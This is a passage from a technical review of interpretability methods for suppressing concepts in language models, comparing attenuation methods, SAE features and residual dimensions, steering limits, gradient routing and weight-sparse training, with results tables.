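The limited range has a hard edge. In the example above, an activation of 5.4 stays as it is and one of 5.6 becomes zero. Fereidouni and colleagues replace the edge with a gradual method called attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP). It multiplies an activation $a$ by one minus the probability that it signals the target concept $c$:

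$$a' = \bigl(1 - \pi(a)\bigr)\, a, \qquad \pi(a) = \frac{p(a \mid c)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} p(a \mid c_m)}$$

Here $p(a \mid c_m)$ is how often the unit takes a value near $a$ on examples of concept $c_m$, and $k$ is the number of concepts. Activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's average stay unchanged.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 8, and the densities at that value are 0.30 for the target concept and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for three other concepts. Then $\pi$ is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75, and APP reduces the activation to 2. If the activation is instead 3, and the densities there are 0.02 for the target and 0.38 for the others combined, $\pi$ is 0.05 and APP reduces the activation only to 2.85.

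The formula assumes that all $k$ concepts are equally common. A unit that carries no information about them therefore has a $\pi$ of $1/k$, and APP damps it by 25 per cent when there are four concepts and 7 per cent when there are 14. The measured increases in perplexity fit this. When the researchers applied APP to Gemma's residual-stream dimensions, perplexity rose by 0.57 and 0.39 in the two tests with four concepts, and by 0.08 in the test with 14.

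The assumption would matter more in safety work, because unwanted behaviour is usually rare. If the target concept in the first example occurred at one token in 1,000, the probability that it was present at an activation of 8 would be about 0.9 per cent, not 75 per cent. APP would still remove three quarters of the activation, nearly always from harmless text. Using the true frequency in the formula would avoid this, but APP would then suppress almost nothing.

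### Features compared with dimensions

Fereidouni and colleagues applied APP and four other methods to residual-stream dimensions and to SAE features. They tested Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. The table averages the results over five classification tests. "Gap" is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the drop on other concepts, in percentage points, so higher is better. The other columns show the rise in perplexity. The Gemma features come from the SAE with about 65,000 features, 93 of them active at a time.

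| Model | Method | Dimensions: gap | Dimensions: perplexity | Features: gap | Features: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Zeroing | 11.0 | +18.35 | 27.6 | +3.78 |
| Gemma | Range only | 11.4 | +1.35 | 30.7 | +0.52 |
| Gemma | Damping by distance from the concept's average | 9.1 | +0.71 | 31.7 | +0.34 |
| Gemma | AurA | 5.6 | +1.98 | 43.9 | +0.42 |
| Gemma | APP | 16.3 | +0.28 | 40.8 | +0.18 |
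| DeepSeek | Zeroing | 8.8 | +4.28 | 26.7 | +18.63 |
| DeepSeek | Range only | 10.9 | +0.95 | 38.7 | +7.93 |
| DeepSeek | Damping by distance from the concept's average | 9.0 | +0.49 | 37.1 | +6.41 |
| DeepSeek | AurA | 7.6 | +0.32 | 45.2 | +3.77 |
| DeepSeek | APP | 14.3 | +0.13 | 42.1 | +3.51 |

In both models, every method was more selective on average when applied to features rather than dimensions, and the choice of unit affected selectivity more than the choice of method did. In Gemma, using features also reduced the increase in perplexity, but changing the method reduced it more. Zeroing dimensions raised perplexity by 18.35, zeroing features raised it by 3.78, and applying APP to dimensions raised it by 0.28.

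In the DeepSeek model, suppressing features raised perplexity more than suppressing dimensions did for every method and every test. The researchers say this model shows the same trends as Gemma, which is true of selectivity but not of perplexity. The difference may be partly because suppressing features removed more of the target concept. That doesn't fully explain it, because in the emotion test APP lowered accuracy on the target by about the same amount with either unit (10.6 points with dimensions, 9.8 with features), yet perplexity rose by 0.03 with dimensions and by 1.32 with features.

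The result is the opposite on Gemma when the amounts removed are similar. On DBpedia, range-limited zeroing of dimensions lowered performance on the target category by 35.7 points and on other categories by 18.9 points, and raised perplexity by 0.70. APP on features lowered target performance slightly more, by 41.1 points, but lowered performance on other categories by only 1.2 points and raised perplexity by only 0.11. Whether features reduce side effects therefore seems to depend on the model or the particular SAE.

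The side effects also depend on the concept being removed. Using APP to remove one news topic from Gemma through the same SAE lowered accuracy on the other topics by only 2.2 points. Removing one part of speech the same way lowered accuracy on the others by 27.8 points, about half of the 58.1 points lost on the target. Zeroing the features instead lowered accuracy on every part of speech by the same 67.6 points. An SAE with fewer features but more of them active at once reduced APP's loss on the other parts of speech to 14.4 points, so part of the damage came from the choice of SAE.

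These experiments provide little evidence about MLP neurons, because the researchers suppressed dimensions of the residual stream. They also intervened only after the last layer, at the token where the model gives its answer. By that point, the stream mostly determines which word comes next, so the intervention may block the word "sports" while leaving the model's knowledge of sport intact. Removing a behaviour such as toxic text would require intervening at many tokens and probably in earlier layers, where the change can affect what later layers compute.

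### The part the autoencoder does not reproduce

An SAE can worsen a model's outputs even when no feature is suppressed. If the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction, the rest of the model no longer receives the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(h)$, which may contain information it needs.

The figures for parts of speech suggest that this loss can be large. Zeroing features lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for the target and the other parts of speech, so accuracy probably fell to zero. If it did, the starting accuracy must have differed between the four SAEs for the same model, because the drops ranged from 58.3 to 68.0 points. Zeroing the model's own dimensions lowered accuracy by 71.0 points, so the intact model scored at least that much. If this reading is right, passing the activations through an SAE lowered Gemma's accuracy by at least 3 to 13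 points before the researchers suppressed anything, and the table above omits that loss.

A researcher can avoid this by subtracting the suppressed part of a feature from the original vector:

$$h' = h - (1 - \alpha)\, f_i(h)\, d_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the feature that remains. Everything else in $h$ stays the same, including $\varepsilon(h)$. The drawback is that $\varepsilon(h)$ may also contain part of the unwanted behaviour, which would then survive.

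### Features that harm unrelated abilities

Experiments that amplify SAE features provide further evidence that they are not precise units. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified features linked to refusal in a Phi model and a Llama model. Both became more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but their overall performance declined. Amplifying a philosophy feature unrelated to safety also lowered Phi's benchmark scores. The paper concludes that the problem lies in feature steering generally, and that the features it tested lack modularity. It suggests steering only on suspicious prompts to avoid degrading responses to ordinary requests.

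*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports similar damage in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. The researchers amplified, one at a time, three features in layer 22 that had ranked highest on a set of reasoning problems. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA's science questions.

| Amplified feature | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
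| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Two of the steered models scored below that, which suggests that they often failed to give a valid answer. The AIME figures are less reliable because that competition has few problems. Amplifying random features by the same amount might do equal damage, so the experiment doesn't show that these three features are unusually harmful.

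Amplification is also a harsher test than suppression. Suppressing a feature removes at most what it normally contributes and changes nothing at tokens where it is inactive, while amplifying it can push the residual stream to values that never occurred in training. These results therefore show that amplifying a single feature can affect many abilities, but they do not show that suppressing it would do the same.

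Not every intervention on features causes such damage. *YaPO* (2026) learns a steering vector in the space of SAE features, instead of choosing features by their labels, and uses it to adapt a model's answers to different cultures. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU stayed close to the unsteered model's in every language tested. The same was true of the other steering methods compared, including ones that don't use an SAE, so the result can't be attributed to the features. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, so it could have missed a loss of fluency.

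### How far steering can go before fluency fails

Steering along a direction doesn't require an SAE. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied what limits it in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 50 concepts. They added a direction $v$ to the residual stream with strength $\alpha$. For a small change, the total probability of words that express the concept rises by about

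$$\alpha\; \sigma_p(Jv)\; \sigma_p(r)\; \mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where $J$ converts a change in the stream into changes in the token scores, and $r$ is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the direction changes the output. The second, responsiveness, equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when $q$ is 50 per cent but about 0.03 when $q$ is 0.1 per cent, so steering has little effect on words that the context makes very unlikely. The third, alignment, is whether the change favours the concept's words over other words.

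Shafran and Geva raised the steering strength in steps and had another language model grade the text to find where fluency fails. While fluency stayed at or above 80 per cent of its maximum, about 94.5 per cent of the increase in probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. Large shifts to less likely tokens appeared only at strengths of about 10 or more, when fluency had fallen below 60 per cent. These shifts were clearest in Llama and Mistral, while in Gemma and Qwen the increase went mostly to likely tokens even under strong steering.

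Random directions produced the same pattern as learned ones, so the limit seems to come from the context rather than from a poor choice of direction. The limit is looser than it sounds, because 2.5 per cent of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens. It may also matter less for suppression, which only has to move probability from unwanted words to others that already fit the context.

Another problem for suppression is that the best direction for a concept changes with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, so they were nearly at right angles. When a concept's direction was poorly aligned with the best one for the context, adding it sometimes made the concept's words less likely. Subtracting it in the same context should then make them more likely, so subtracting a fixed direction to suppress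 insults may reduce them on average but encourage them in some conversations.

The formula also applies to side effects, if $r$ marks words that matter for grammar instead of the unwanted concept. Capacity multiplies the effect on both, so a direction that strongly changes the output can do more harm as well as more good. A random direction of equal length is therefore a weak control. Directions found by subtracting average activations without the concept from those with it had a median capacity 90 per cent higher than random ones. In the researchers' approximation, the overall change in the output grows with the square of capacity, so a direction found this way would change the output about 3.6 times as much as a random one. A fairer control would be a random direction lengthened until it changed the output as much as the direction being tested.

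Choosing directions that strongly affect the output improves the balance between concept and fluency. Shafran and Geva trained linear probes to detect each concept using only the 128 directions that most affect the output. The median steering score, which combines concept and fluency, rose by between 17 and 118 per cent depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. However, the restricted probes often did no better than the simple difference between averages.

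A researcher who knows which other function is at risk can also protect its direction, as Feng and colleagues did for refusal. This method can't protect functions nobody has thought to measure, because their directions haven't been identified.

### The case for well-chosen neurons

Some researchers doubt that better units than neurons are needed. Arora and colleagues argued in 2025 that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits built from learned features, given a good method for estimating each neuron's influence. The small neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues found support this for narrow functions, such as following "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

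Better selection alone can greatly reduce side effects. When Wang and colleagues suppressed programming ability in Qwen3-4B, changing only the method for ranking neurons avoided most of the damage to mathematical ability. Comparing SAE features with poorly chosen neurons will therefore exaggerate the advantage of features.

To settle the question, researchers would have to suppress MLP neurons and SAE features in the same layers, using the best selection method for each, until the unwanted behaviour fell by the same amount. They could then compare the effects on grammar, knowledge and refusal. The results from Gemma suggest that suppressing features would have fewer side effects for topics that are easy to tell apart. The result for grammar is harder to predict, since parts of speech remained entangled even in the SAE.

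### Confining knowledge to removable parts

If a finished model has no clean units, researchers can try to create them during training. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, assigns part of the network to the knowledge that developers may later want to remove. Training normally adjusts every weight after each batch of text. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments according to the text's label:

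$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $L$ is the loss, and $m_i(x)$ is 1 if weight $i$ may learn from text $x$ and 0 otherwise. If only the assigned part learns from texts about weapons, developers can erase that part after training. Null-space editing instead protects other text when someone changes a finished model.

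*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops a variant called selective gradient masking and uses it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The paper compares masking with the usual alternative, which is to filter unwanted texts out of the training data. A weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Masking gave a better trade-off than either filter, with a higher loss on biology for a given loss on other subjects. A filter has to keep or discard whole articles, so it either leaves some biology in the data or loses useful text about other subjects.

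The method is still unproven at a much larger scale. One of its two main tests used Wikipedia, which is a tiny fraction of the text that commercial models learn from. The other, in which researchers removed one of two languages, used simple synthetic stories.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found serious problems with a similar method, which divided the neurons in each MLP block into two groups. One group learned only from passages repeated in the training data, which models tend to memorise word for word, and the other learned only from the rest. The resulting model was worse than a normally trained one even before any neurons were removed. The longer the model was trained, the more removing the memorisation neurons damaged its predictions on new text.

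A likely reason is that masking controls which neurons learn from a text but not which neurons the model uses. All the neurons are active during training, so the general ones can come to depend on the memorisation neurons' output. The memorisation neurons also have to learn ordinary grammar to predict the repeated passages. Suppressing them can therefore still cause side effects, even though each neuron had an assigned purpose from the start.

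Biology articles contain ordinary grammar too, so selective gradient masking also risks making grammar depend on the removable part of the model. It may get better results because the method differs, or because a subject is easier to separate from general language than a set of repeated but otherwise unrelated passages. Testing minimal pairs before and after the removal would show whether grammar had become dependent on that part.

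### Training with few connections

Another approach limits how many connections each neuron has, without assigning a purpose to any part of the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models in which most weights are zero. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, training keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, sets the rest to zero, and keeps fewer as it goes on. In the sparsest models, less than 1 per cent of the weights remain.

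In an ordinary model with a 768-dimensional residual stream, a neuron usually reads from and writes to all 768 dimensions. If only 1 per cent of its weights remained, it would read from about eight dimensions and write to about eight, so suppressing it would directly affect far fewer other computations.

The smallest circuits for a set of simple tasks were about a sixteenth the size in sparse models as in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Mean ablation confirmed that the circuits were necessary and sufficient for their tasks. Smaller circuits are less likely to overlap, but mean ablation doesn't show that the neurons in a circuit have no other function. To find out, researchers would have to remove one circuit and measure performance on the other tasks.

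*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial share of the weights remaining in sparse models have an understandable function, but that this isn't true of ordinary models. The models compared were small, and included a sparse model trained on code, a pair of models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary model with 70 million parameters.

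For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, so developers could recover some of the lost capability by making the model bigger, though this would take more computation.

Developers can't apply weight-sparse training directly to a model they have already trained, but they can train a sparse model alongside it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* connects the two with linear maps called bridges, which translate activations from one model into those of the other. In principle, a researcher could find a behaviour's circuit in the sparse model, suppress it and use the bridges to make the corresponding change in the original model. However, the original model's neurons would still be shared between behaviours, so a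 change without side effects in the sparse model could still have them in the original.
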